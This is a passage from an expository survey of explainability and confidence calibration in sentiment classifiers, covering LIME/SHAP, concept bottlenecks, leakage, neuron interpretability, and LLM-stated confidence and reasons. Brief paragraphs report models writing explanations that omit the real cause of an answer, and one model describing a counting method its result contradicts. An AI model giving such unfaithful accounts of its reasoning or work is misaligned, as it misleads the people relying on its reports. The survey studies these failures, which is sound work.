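LIME and SHAP work with the classifier's probabilities. Temperature scaling changes those probabilities, so it can change an explanation even though it leaves every label as it was. In the "not bad" example, a temperature of 2 changes the scores from 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7 to about 0.5, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.60. The Shapley value of "not" drops from 0.25 to 0.15, while that of "bad" stays at about −0.05. "Not" used to be five times as important as "bad", and now it is only about three times as important. (Calculating the values from the raw scores, before softmax, avoids this. A temperature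 of 2 then halves every value and leaves the proportions alone.)

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, tested whether calibrating a classifier makes explanations of its outputs better. They used only image classifiers, on photographs of food, birds and everyday objects, and applied the same explanation methods before and after calibration. The largest changes were in two methods that, like LIME, use only the classifier's outputs. They left out LIME and SHAP, which they considered slow and not entirely suited to images.

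In all but one combination of network and method, calibration raised the share of images whose explanation beat a random one on the deletion test. The gain was clearest for Meaningful Perturbation, which looks for the smallest part of an image whose removal lowers the score most. The deletion test rewards nearly the same thing, so the method's good result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Scafarto and colleagues acknowledge that the test seems to favour methods that highlight whole regions over those that pick out fine detail.

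Calibrating a classifier on ordinary inputs may not be enough, since perturbation-based explanation methods run it on altered ones. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) prove how this affects estimates of which features matter to a model overall. The improvement that a set of features seems to bring equals the information in the model's output about the correct label, minus the model's calibration error when it is given only those features, plus a term for the choice of baseline. Informative features can therefore look useless if the model is badly calibrated on altered inputs.

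They propose a separate temperature for each level of damage, for example one for inputs with 10–20% missing and another for 20–30%. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested this on three image classifiers. The classifiers' calibration error tended to grow as more pixels were removed, and the extra temperatures reduced the maximum error by 85–96%. The explanations also agreed better with the parts of the image that people considered important, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

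The guarantee for a single explanation is much weaker. With 95% probability, the average squared error in the scores is at most twice the calibration error plus about 4.9. But Shapley values for a probability always lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error can't exceed 4 even without this guarantee. The experiments covered only images and tabular data, so it's unclear how much the method would help with text.

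### Does the classifier use the right clause?

In "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible", the second clause decides the polarity. VADER and SenticNet use explicit rules for "but", so a reader can check how they treat such a sentence. Several neural methods are supposed to learn the rule, and the usual evidence for this is higher accuracy. But a network could label this sentence correctly just because it contains "bad".

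In *PERCY*, Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023) used post hoc explanations to check whether sentiment classifiers relied on the clause that should decide a sentence's label. They trained 40 classifiers, combining two kinds of network with different word vectors and training methods, and tested them on film reviews and tweets. The test sentences had two clauses joined by "but", "yet", "though" or "while". Under the study's rules, the deciding clause is the one after "but" or "yet", or the one before "though" or "while".

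A sentence counted as a success if it met three conditions:

- The label was correct.
- The words in the deciding clause contributed more to it than those in the other clause.
- The difference was statistically significant.

The researchers measured the contributions with LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one.

The best of the 40 classifiers, which had 82% accuracy, succeeded on only 24.7% of the sentences. SentiBERT, a version of BERT designed to capture how phrases combine, labelled about 88% of the film sentences correctly in several set-ups but succeeded on fewer than 10%. Classifiers' ranks on accuracy were almost unrelated to their ranks on this test, with a Kendall's τ of at most 0.15.

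The low scores don't mean that the classifiers used the wrong clause in the other 75% of sentences. Many clauses have fewer than ten words, so even a real difference between two clauses may not be statistically significant. Some of the sentences also have no contrast. One review says that a "crass, contrived" sequel not only fails but also makes viewers doubt their affection for the original. Both halves are negative, so it isn't an error for a classifier to rely on the first.

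The results also depend on the explanation method. The three methods ranked the classifiers fairly similarly, but one classifier succeeded on 11.6% of the tweets according to LIME and 21.7% according to integrated gradients, so at least one of those figures must be a poor measure of what the network did. The study still shows that accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned the rule, since a network that had only learned to spot "horrible" would have the same accuracy.

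### Good reasons and high confidence

A classifier can label a text correctly and confidently for bad reasons. Tung and colleagues describe a BERT classifier that correctly labelled an Amazon review negative with high confidence. The words LIME ranked as most important to that label included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When the researchers removed some of these words, the label changed to positive, although the review still complained that the book was too slow. Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a favourable review changed its label to negative. LIME's explanation was therefore faithful enough for the researchers to use it to fool the classifier.

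Tung and colleagues call a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. This differs from the SenticNet sense, which is about confidence scores. Their program, TOKI, checks the reasoning automatically. It runs an explanation method such as LIME on correctly labelled training texts and collects the important words for each label. It then groups words with similar vectors and keeps the groups close in meaning to the label's name. For a new text, it matches each important word to the most similar word in its collection. If the words related to the label have at least as much total importance as the unrelated ones, TOKI accepts the prediction.

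The researchers tested TOKI on about 8,000 correct predictions, sorted into trustworthy and untrustworthy using human judgements. They compared it with a rule that accepts any prediction with at least 90% confidence. In the table, the column for accepting everything comes from the number of trustworthy predictions in each collection. The last two columns give the share of untrustworthy predictions each method caught.

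| Texts | Accuracy if you accept everything | Accuracy of confidence rule | Accuracy of TOKI with LIME | Caught by confidence rule | Caught by TOKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 86.9% | 77.1% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 63.8% |
| Posts about mental health | 62.0% | 61.5% | 87.8% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| Hate speech | 90.8% | 64.0% | 93.3% | 60.5% | 66.1% |
| Software problem reports | 98.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 20.0% | 68.9% |
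| Mixed texts | 92.2% | 86.1% | 92.2% | 10.5% | 73.7% |

TOKI beat the confidence rule on every collection. The paper's abstract reports 142% higher accuracy, but the results don't support that figure. The widest gap, 93.3% against 64.0%, is a 46% improvement. Accuracy is also a poor measure when most predictions are trustworthy. Accepting every prediction is as accurate as TOKI on the mixed texts and more accurate on the software reports, but it catches no untrustworthy predictions. TOKI caught 14 of the 19 among the mixed texts, and the confidence rule caught 2.

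The comparison doesn't test the main use of a confidence score, which is to warn that a label may be wrong. Every prediction in the test had the correct label, so the confidence rule could succeed only by detecting bad reasons, which even a perfectly calibrated score isn't designed to do. A user who wants to know whether a label is likely to be right and whether the reasons for it make sense needs two separate checks.

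TOKI also checks only the reasons that the explanation method gives it. For the hate speech and mental health posts, the researchers counted a prediction as trustworthy if at least half of the words in its explanation were among those that people had marked as relevant. This criterion measures the explanation's plausibility. If LIME highlighted "horrible" in a negative review when the network had relied on the reviewer's name instead, TOKI would count the prediction as trustworthy.

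## Neural classifiers with named concepts and emotions inside

LIME and SHAP can only estimate what led a network to its label, whereas the concepts and emotions that SenticNet 7 reports determine its label. Researchers have tried to trace neural classifiers' labels to concepts in the same way, either by building named concepts into the network or by finding concepts that a trained network already uses.

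### A layer of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a network scores the text on every concept in a list. A linear layer then predicts the label from a weighted sum of these scores. The concept scores are the bottleneck because the linear layer receives no other input.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, describe a restaurant review that praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. The three concepts in this table come from their example, but the numbers are made up:

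| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution to "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | 0.9 | −2.5 | −2.25 |
| Amazing flavors | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Generous portion sizes | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The total is −0.95. With two labels, the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−total)), which is 28%, so the classifier labels the review negative with 72% confidence. Without "Overpriced", the total would be 1.30 and the probability of "positive" would be 79%. Anyone can check this sum, and the contributions faithfully explain the last step, as VADER's word scores do.

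Sun and colleagues ran this test on a real classifier. When they removed "Overpriced", the classifier's predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, including its prediction for the lobster review. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly complaining of high prices. For the other 564, either that model misclassified the review or the "Overpriced" score was responding to something besides price.

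*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that gets its concept scores from GPT-4. GPT-4 answers a question about each concept, such as how the review describes the variety of the menu, and copies a phrase from the review as evidence. The program converts each answer to +1, −1 or 0. GPT-4 also proposes the concepts, after seeing texts that the current version of the classifier gets wrong. If the only concepts are "atmosphere" and "food quality", a five-star review and a three-star review that both praise these get identical scores, even if the three-star review finds the menu limited. Adding "menu variety" as a concept gives the two reviews different scores.

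That takes a call to GPT-4 for every concept and every text. Sun and colleagues train a network to produce the scores instead:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts that are typical of each label, for example 248 for Yelp reviews.
2. A separate network turns every concept and every training text into a vector. The similarity of the two vectors is the text's score for that concept.
3. The program changes a score to zero if it is negative, or if ChatGPT listed the concept under a different label from the text's correct one.
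4. A transformer learns to predict these scores from the text.
5. The linear layer learns to predict the label from the transformer's scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

### Accuracy and human ratings

The concepts cost very little accuracy. These are Sun and colleagues' results with RoBERTa as the transformer:

| Texts | Concepts, without step 3 | Concepts, with step 3 | Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa |
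|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Ludan and colleagues' classifier averaged 89.6% on three sentiment datasets, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. It did much worse at detecting fake news, scoring 75.5% compared with 95.0%. They suggest that sentiment is easy to split into separate judgements, such as those about food and price, but the truth of a claim may depend on when someone made it.

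High accuracy doesn't show that the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. To test this, Sun and colleagues showed crowd workers a concept with its highest-scoring texts and asked them to rate the match from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a system that had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. On film reviews the two systems tied at 3.47. One reason may be concepts like "Clever and unexpected humor", whose top five texts include "it's laughing at us" and a complaint about jokes that rely on "spit in the eye". That score seems to be high for any discussion of humour, good or bad.

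Workers also compared the two systems' explanations of the same label, and preferred Sun and colleagues' in 50% of cases and the other system's in about 29%. These figures are approximate because the published shares add up to only 92.4%. The comparison measures plausibility, although Sun and colleagues call it a test of faithfulness.

Ludan and colleagues had crowd workers answer the same questions as GPT-4. For restaurant reviews, GPT-4's answers matched the workers' 82% of the time on average. For fake news the figure was 57%, partly because GPT-4 judged whether an article's facts could be checked even though it had no outside sources. Simpler concepts might help. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses single adjectives to classify hate speech, on the grounds that people can easily understand and verify them.

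### Leakage

A concept score can also contain information that helps predict the label but doesn't fit the concept's meaning. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) calls this leakage.

Suppose one concept is "mentions breakfast", and good and bad reviews mention breakfast equally often. The network scores every good review 0.61 on this concept and every bad one 0.59, a difference most readers would ignore. But the linear layer can subtract 0.60 and multiply by 100, which gives +1 for good reviews and −1 for bad ones, or probabilities of 73% and 27% for "positive". The classifier then labels every review correctly while giving breakfast as a false reason.

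*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) puts the condition for this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Y is the label, Cᵢ is whether concept *i* is really present, and Ĉᵢ is the network's score for it. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If half the reviews are good, the left side is 1 bit in the breakfast example and the right side is 0.

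*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates the effect on artificial datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the label. A bottleneck with continuous scores still predicted the label with high accuracy. Rounding each score to yes or no lowered the accuracy to about 50%, where it should have been. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may be a problem for these networks whatever form the scores take, so rounding may not always be enough.

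Sun and colleagues use continuous scores, and their third training step adds another way for the label to leak into them. A positive review that complains about prices gets a target of zero for "Overpriced", because ChatGPT listed that concept under "negative". The network therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". Sun and colleagues describe the step as a correction, and it probably does fix some bad scores, but a low score for "Overpriced" no longer means that the customer was content with the price. The step raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, and part of that gain could be leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in the label-free bottleneck, an image classifier whose formula for training concept scores Sun and colleagues adopted.

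Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how well Sun and colleagues' method detects its own concepts. On encyclopedia topics, it labelled 99.4% of texts correctly in one test, the same as an ordinary classifier, but its F1 score for detecting concepts was only 42%. Across ten combinations of network and dataset, the concept F1 score ranged from 25% to 69%. The comparison may be a little harsh, because Bhan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, another language model supplied the concept labels, and continuous scores had to be converted to yes or no. Still, a classifier can evidently label nearly every text correctly even when its concept scores often don't match their names.

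Their own method adds an unnamed channel beside the concepts during training, to absorb information that might otherwise leak into them. It keeps adding concepts until the classifier does almost as well without the channel, then removes the channel. The concept F1 scores rise to between 62% and 99%, with 12 to 19 concepts instead of 41 to 78. Some of the concept names are still odd. In one news story, changing "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and the drug "Celebrex" to "AI" sensibly changed the label from business to science and technology, but the concept behind the new label was "Security and identification methods".

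### SenteCon and SenticVec

*SenteCon* (Lin and Morency, 2023) takes its concepts from existing word lists such as LIWC, in which experts sorted about 6,500 words into categories, including emotions like anger and sadness. A network turns each word in a category into a vector, and SenteCon averages these vectors. A sentence's score for the category is the cosine similarity between the sentence's vector and that average. "He slammed the door" could therefore score highly on anger even if none of its words are on the list. A linear layer then turns the category scores into a label.

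SenteCon's scores are close to what SenticNet's emotion links provide, and they take account of context. When a sentence used "dark" to mean either "sinister" or "dim", its scores were more similar on average to those of synonyms for the intended meaning (0.61) than to those of synonyms for the other meaning (0.49). On sentences from film reviews, counting LIWC words gave 67.8% accuracy and SenteCon gave 86.5%. After Lin and Morency fine-tuned the network, SenteCon reached 93.4%, the same as the network without the categories.

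Fine-tuning made the category names less accurate. Lin and Morency collected human ratings of 100 lines from the sitcom *Friends* for 52 LIWC categories, with six people rating every line for each category. SenteCon's scores agreed with the ratings better than word counts did before fine-tuning, but worse afterward. Lin and Morency say the reason isn't obvious, but leakage would explain it. Fine-tuning rearranges the vectors to make the label easier to predict, so a category that has little to do with the label can start to carry information about it.

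Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2024), in *SenticVec*, store sentiment scores for 388,158 tokens, which are mostly single words. Each token has 19 scores, one from each of 19 labelled datasets, because a word can have a different feel in financial news and in film reviews. To get the scores, they train a classifier with attention on each dataset and calculate

score = (*a* − smallest *a*) / (largest *a* − smallest *a*) × label

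where *a* is the word's attention weight in a sentence and the label is +1 or −1. For the negative sentence "The plot was dreadful", the weights might be 0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.75. "Dreadful" then gets −1, "plot" gets −0.14 and the other two get 0. The final score is the word's average over all the sentences in which it appears. One sentence alone is poor evidence, since the formula gives its most heavily weighted word a full +1 or −1 even if the writer was lukewarm.

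A small network labels a new text using each word's stored scores and part of speech. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to RoBERTa's with 1/7,723 as many trainable weights. According to their equations, the network processes each word separately, averages the results, and applies one last linear step before softmax. If so, every word adds its own fixed amount to the raw score, and the program could list those amounts as a complete explanation. But "not" would then have to push the score the same way in "not good" and "not bad".

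SenticVec's entries are easy to look up, but they record only degrees of positive and negative, not emotions or concepts. The scores come from attention weights, so the dispute over what those weights explain applies to every entry.

### Confidence from a bottleneck

None of the published evaluations of the bottlenecks and SenteCon focuses on calibration. Sun and colleagues evaluate accuracy, efficiency and faithfulness, while Ludan and colleagues, Bhan and colleagues, and Lin and Morency measure accuracy and how well the concepts or categories match human or machine judgements. A bottleneck that outputs a probability has a confidence score, but these results do not show whether that score is calibrated.

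Temperature scaling would be a simple way to calibrate such a classifier. It would divide every concept's contribution by the same number, so the explanation would keep its proportions. In the lobster example, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "negative" from 72% to 62%, but "Overpriced" still counts 2.5 times as much as "Amazing flavors".

The concept scores need to be checked separately. The network learned to match similarities between vectors, so a score of 0.9 for "Overpriced" isn't a 90% probability that the review complains about price. Readers also can't see how the network got from the text to that score. This is true of every bottleneck here, including the one that uses GPT-4, because the phrase GPT-4 quotes may not have determined its answer.

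### Sentiment and emotions in trained networks

Networks can develop readable features without being trained to. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 neurons tracked sentiment, although the training data had no sentiment labels. That neuron alone could classify film reviews with about 92% accuracy. When the researchers held its value high or low as the network generated new reviews, the reviews were positive or negative accordingly.

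In 2023, Curt Tigges and colleagues found something similar in larger language models, but spread over many neurons. Positive and negative texts separated along a direction in the models' vectors, meaning a fixed mixture of the vectors' numbers. To test whether a model used this direction, they removed each vector's component along it. On film-review sentences, this eliminated 76% of the model's accuracy above chance. If guessing gives 50%, a model that had been right 90% of the time would fall to about 60%.

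Removing the sentiment direction only at commas eliminated 36%. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must have been using it to store a summary of the preceding words. An explanation that lists only emotional words would leave out this step.

Emotions also correspond to directions in a language model's internal vectors. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal vectors over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral text. The result is an "emotion vector", and its similarity to the model's current internal vector shows how active that emotion is.

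The emotion vectors respond to situations as well as words. The researchers wrote 12 messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a person who had forgotten their mother's birthday, and the vector for the implied emotion generally responded strongly. In another test, they changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, and the emotion vectors' activity changed with it.

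Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and calculated an Elo rating for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77% of them with "blissful" added, or 15% with "hostile". They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

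These are strong results about the model's preferences, but choosing activities is a different task from labelling a review. To show that the "angry" vector causes the model to label a review negative, researchers would have to remove or change that vector during labelling, as Tigges and colleagues did with sentiment. It can also be unclear whose emotion a vector represents. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, including one about an eviction notice, probably because the model was about to write a sympathetic reply. SenticNet, by contrast, specifies that the murderer attracts anger and the victim attracts sadness.

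The name of each of these features is a researcher's hypothesis about what a direction represents. The calculations that produce the feature remain opaque. Most of the calculations between the feature and the output are also opaque, because no linear layer receives only named concepts.

### How many meanings does a neuron have?

Those calculations would be easier to understand if each neuron had a single meaning, as Radford's sentiment neuron seemed to. Many researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons because some respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

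Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron raised the probability of "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another.

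Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, there would be too many to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. Keeping 320 per layer would still leave 256,000 activations to read for a 20-token review in a 40-layer model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

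A few well-chosen neurons can still be useful classifiers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled texts. Turning a neuron's activation into a calibrated confidence score would still require labelled texts.

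## Large language models that state a label, a confidence and a reason

A user can classify text with a large language model without finding the right neurons in it. The user writes a prompt, which is an instruction in plain English, and asks for a label, a confidence score and a reason in one reply. This appears to make the classifier both trustworthy and explainable.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, used such a prompt on 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers of large American companies answer analysts' questions. The prompt instructs the model to act as an analyst and to use only the text, without outside knowledge of the company. It then asks for three things. The last column is a made-up reply for "The food was cold, but the staff were lovely":

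| Field | What the prompt asks for | Made-up reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | A number from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) | 0.20 |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Justification | One or two sentences that cite the text's wording | "Cold" is a complaint, but "lovely" is strong praise for the staff. |

The prompt also defines confidence as certainty about the score, not how extreme the sentiment is. In principle, this prevents the mistake people make when they read VADER's compound score as a measure of confidence.

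This reply meets SenticNet 7's wording for trustworthiness because it includes a confidence score. If the prompt also asked for the emotions in the text and the words that convey them, the reply would meet the wording for explainability too. But a language model writes all three fields the same way, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on each token's probability given the preceding text. Nothing in that process ties 0.80 to a record of past errors, or the justification to the calculation behind 0.20. In this format, the score comes before the justification, so the written justification can't have influenced it.

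The model isn't interpretable either. Researchers can find features for emotions inside such models, but nobody can follow the whole calculation from a review to a score.

### Asking, reading and sampling

Asking for a number is only one way to get a confidence score. Someone with access to the token probabilities can calculate one from those:

P(label) = Π [ p(*tᵢ*) / Σ p(*c*) ]

Here *tᵢ* is the label's *i*-th token, and the sum is over every token *c* that could continue a valid label at that point. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) gives the example of film reviews with five possible labels, where "very positive" and "very negative" begin with the same token.

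Suppose the first token is "very" with probability 0.40, "positive" with 0.30, and "neutral" and "negative" with 0.05 each. The remaining 0.20 belongs to tokens that can't begin a label, such as "The". Dividing by 0.80 raises "very" to 0.50 and "positive" to 0.375. If "positive" then follows "very" 90% of the time, "very positive" gets 45% and is the most probable label, followed by "positive". A user who cares only about polarity should add the two and report 82.5%.

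The third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often the most common label appears. Cook and Song took ten samples at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the model's raw scores and so makes the most likely label even more likely. If two one-token labels have probabilities of 80% and 20%, sampling at this temperature picks the first 94% of the time. All ten samples will agree more than half the time, and the user will then see a confidence of 100%.

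Cook and Song compared these methods on eleven models and five datasets, covering sentiment, news topics, fact-checking and two sets of customer requests. They also tested P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true or false and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. The table gives averages over all the datasets and nine of the models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

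| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (100% every time) | 72.4% | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Ten samples | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Stated percentage | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated level, from "not at all" to "completely" confident | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| P(True) | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Token probabilities | 72.3% | 0.763 | 0.223 |

Confidence estimated from ten samples was hardly better calibrated than claiming 100% every time. The stated levels had the smallest calibration error, but that doesn't show that they are useful for finding mistakes. Cook and Song converted the five levels to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A model with 72% accuracy that always answered "very confident" would be assigned 80% and have an ECE of only 0.08, even though its answer would never help anyone find a mistake.

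Token probabilities were much better at separating right labels from wrong ones. That matters more, because temperature scaling can often correct confidence that is too high overall but can't change the order of the scores. Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to help here, but they didn't test it. Even without it, Qwen 3.5 9B had an ECE of 0.053 with a version of the token method that adjusts for label length, compared with 0.086 for Jev, the commercial classifier. The Qwen result was the best of many combinations, so part of its advantage may be luck.

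These averages cover five very different tasks, so the gap may be larger or smaller for sentiment alone. Earlier studies also disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers compare the two, even when the answers are the same.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most users see only the text a model writes, not its internal probabilities, and that either can be well calibrated when the other isn't. A good calibration result for token probabilities therefore doesn't show that a confidence stated in a reply, such as "0.80", is well calibrated.

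### When the answer is nearly always "high"

In *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment*, Weitl-Harms and Hastings (2026) asked language models to score 50 students' opinions of a game-programming project. Each student had chosen five words, such as "fun" or "confusing", to describe the project, and most had explained their choices. For each student, the models gave a sentiment score from 0 to 1, an explanation, and a confidence level of low, medium or high.

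GPT-4o and GPT-4 each reported high confidence for 42 of the 50 students (84%) and medium for the other eight. When GPT-4o scored the 250 words and their explanations separately, it reported high confidence for 200 (80%), medium for 47 and low for three.

A confidence rating that rarely varies can still be useful if most of the mistakes are among the exceptions. In a test with three labels, GPT-4o classified 47 of the 50 students correctly. Suppose its confidence ratings had applied to those labels. If all three mistakes were among the eight medium ratings, the high ratings would be 100% accurate and the medium ratings only 63%, and a person could catch every mistake by checking those eight students. If all three were among the high ratings, the high ratings would be 93% accurate and the medium ratings 100%, so a person who checked only the medium ratings would miss every mistake. Weitl-Harms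 and Hastings don't report accuracy by confidence level, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

GPT-4o's confidence ratings weren't very stable. It scored the 250 words three times, and its confidence was high every time for 145 words and medium every time for 10. For the other 95 (38%), the rating changed between runs.

The confidence levels may also add little to the sentiment score. In the ten GPT-4o-mini replies that the paper prints, confidence is high whenever the initial score is 0.75 or above and medium whenever it is 0.70 or below, so a reader could work out each confidence level from the score alone. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the same model reported high confidence about at least one very unhappy student. Mixed opinions are probably harder to score, so medium confidence may be reasonable for them, but a score of 0.50 already shows the user that an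 opinion is mixed.

Boustanifar and Mansouri found the same bunching on a much larger scale. They asked seven models to score each earnings call on thirteen measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and climate risk. About 30% of the scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80, and more than 80% came with a confidence between 0.70 and 0.95. Small models can be worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

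The earnings calls have no official correct scores, so Boustanifar and Mansouri checked whether models agreed more when they were confident, and found that they agreed less. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52 overall and 0.48 when both had at least their usual confidence, and it kept falling as the confidence cut-off rose. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because models were most confident about climate and political risk when they found none, and a correlation tends to shrink when most of the scores are the same. But a model's confidence was almost unrelated to how far its score was from the average of all seven models, with a correlation of −0.08. On this evidence, a user can't use the confidence field to pick out the scores that another model would match.

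### Seven models, one text

The seven models agreed most on sentiment, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. About 74% of the variation in sentiment scores came from differences between calls, as scored by the models collectively. Another 10% came from some models giving more positive scores than others in general, and the remaining 16% from models scoring particular calls differently. Two models can therefore rank a set of reviews in nearly the same order and still give different labels to those near a threshold.

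The disagreement also affects conclusions drawn from the scores. When sentiment measured by Qwen's scores was one standard deviation higher, the company's share price did 0.9 percentage points better after the call. With Gemini's scores, the difference was 1.4 points.

Good agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right. The models' average sentiment score correlated at only 0.29 with a standard financial word list, although the error may well lie in the word list. The study mostly used cheap models that were already old by 2026, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Boustanifar and Mansouri report that newer models disagree less, but still substantially.

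The models' written reasons for their sentiment scores were less alike than the scores. The average cosine similarity between two justifications was 0.69, where 1 means the same content. This isn't alarming by itself, because the managers' answers run to about 3,900 words per call, and two readers could cite different passages to support the same good reason.

A more troubling case is a call by the retailer Best Buy in which managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariffs. Qwen scored it 0.00, and its justification also mentioned the tariffs. Both reasons point to a relevant passage, but the scores differ because the models count different things as political risk, and neither reason explains what counts or why.

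For a measure that required a word count, DeepSeek's model wrote that it had divided the number of characters by 4.5. An English word and the space after it take up nearly six characters on average, so this method should give a total that is somewhat too high. The model's totals were about a tenth of the true count, so either it started from a character count that was far too low or it never did the division.

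### Does the reason mention what changed?

Anyone can check a word count, but for most labels, researchers test a written reason by changing the input. For example, they might insert "eventually" into "The waiter brought the bill". A faithful reason should mention the delay if the label changes from neutral to negative, and leave the word out if the label stays the same. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this "if and only if" rule to reward a model during training.

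The overall result is a correlation between whether the inserted words changed the decision and whether the reasons mentioned them. Suppose researchers make 100 insertions:

| | Reason mentions the word | Reason doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes | 12 | 8 |
| Label stays the same | 8 | 72 |

The correlation is

φ = (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 800 / 1600 = 0.5

A perfectly faithful set of reasons would score 1. Both columns are needed because a model could mention every influential word by quoting the whole text each time.

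In the best-known early test of hidden cues, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models often switched to "(A)" and then wrote a sensible-sounding argument for it that didn't mention the pattern. This showed that a fluent explanation could leave out the real cause of an answer. Those models are now several generations old, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such cues change newer models' answers less often. When a cue doesn't change the answer, the explanation doesn't need to mention it, so the test can no longer measure much.

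Their own test asks whether a reason helps someone predict what the model will do next:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset that differs in one or two details, such as the patient's age.
3. Another model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
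4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

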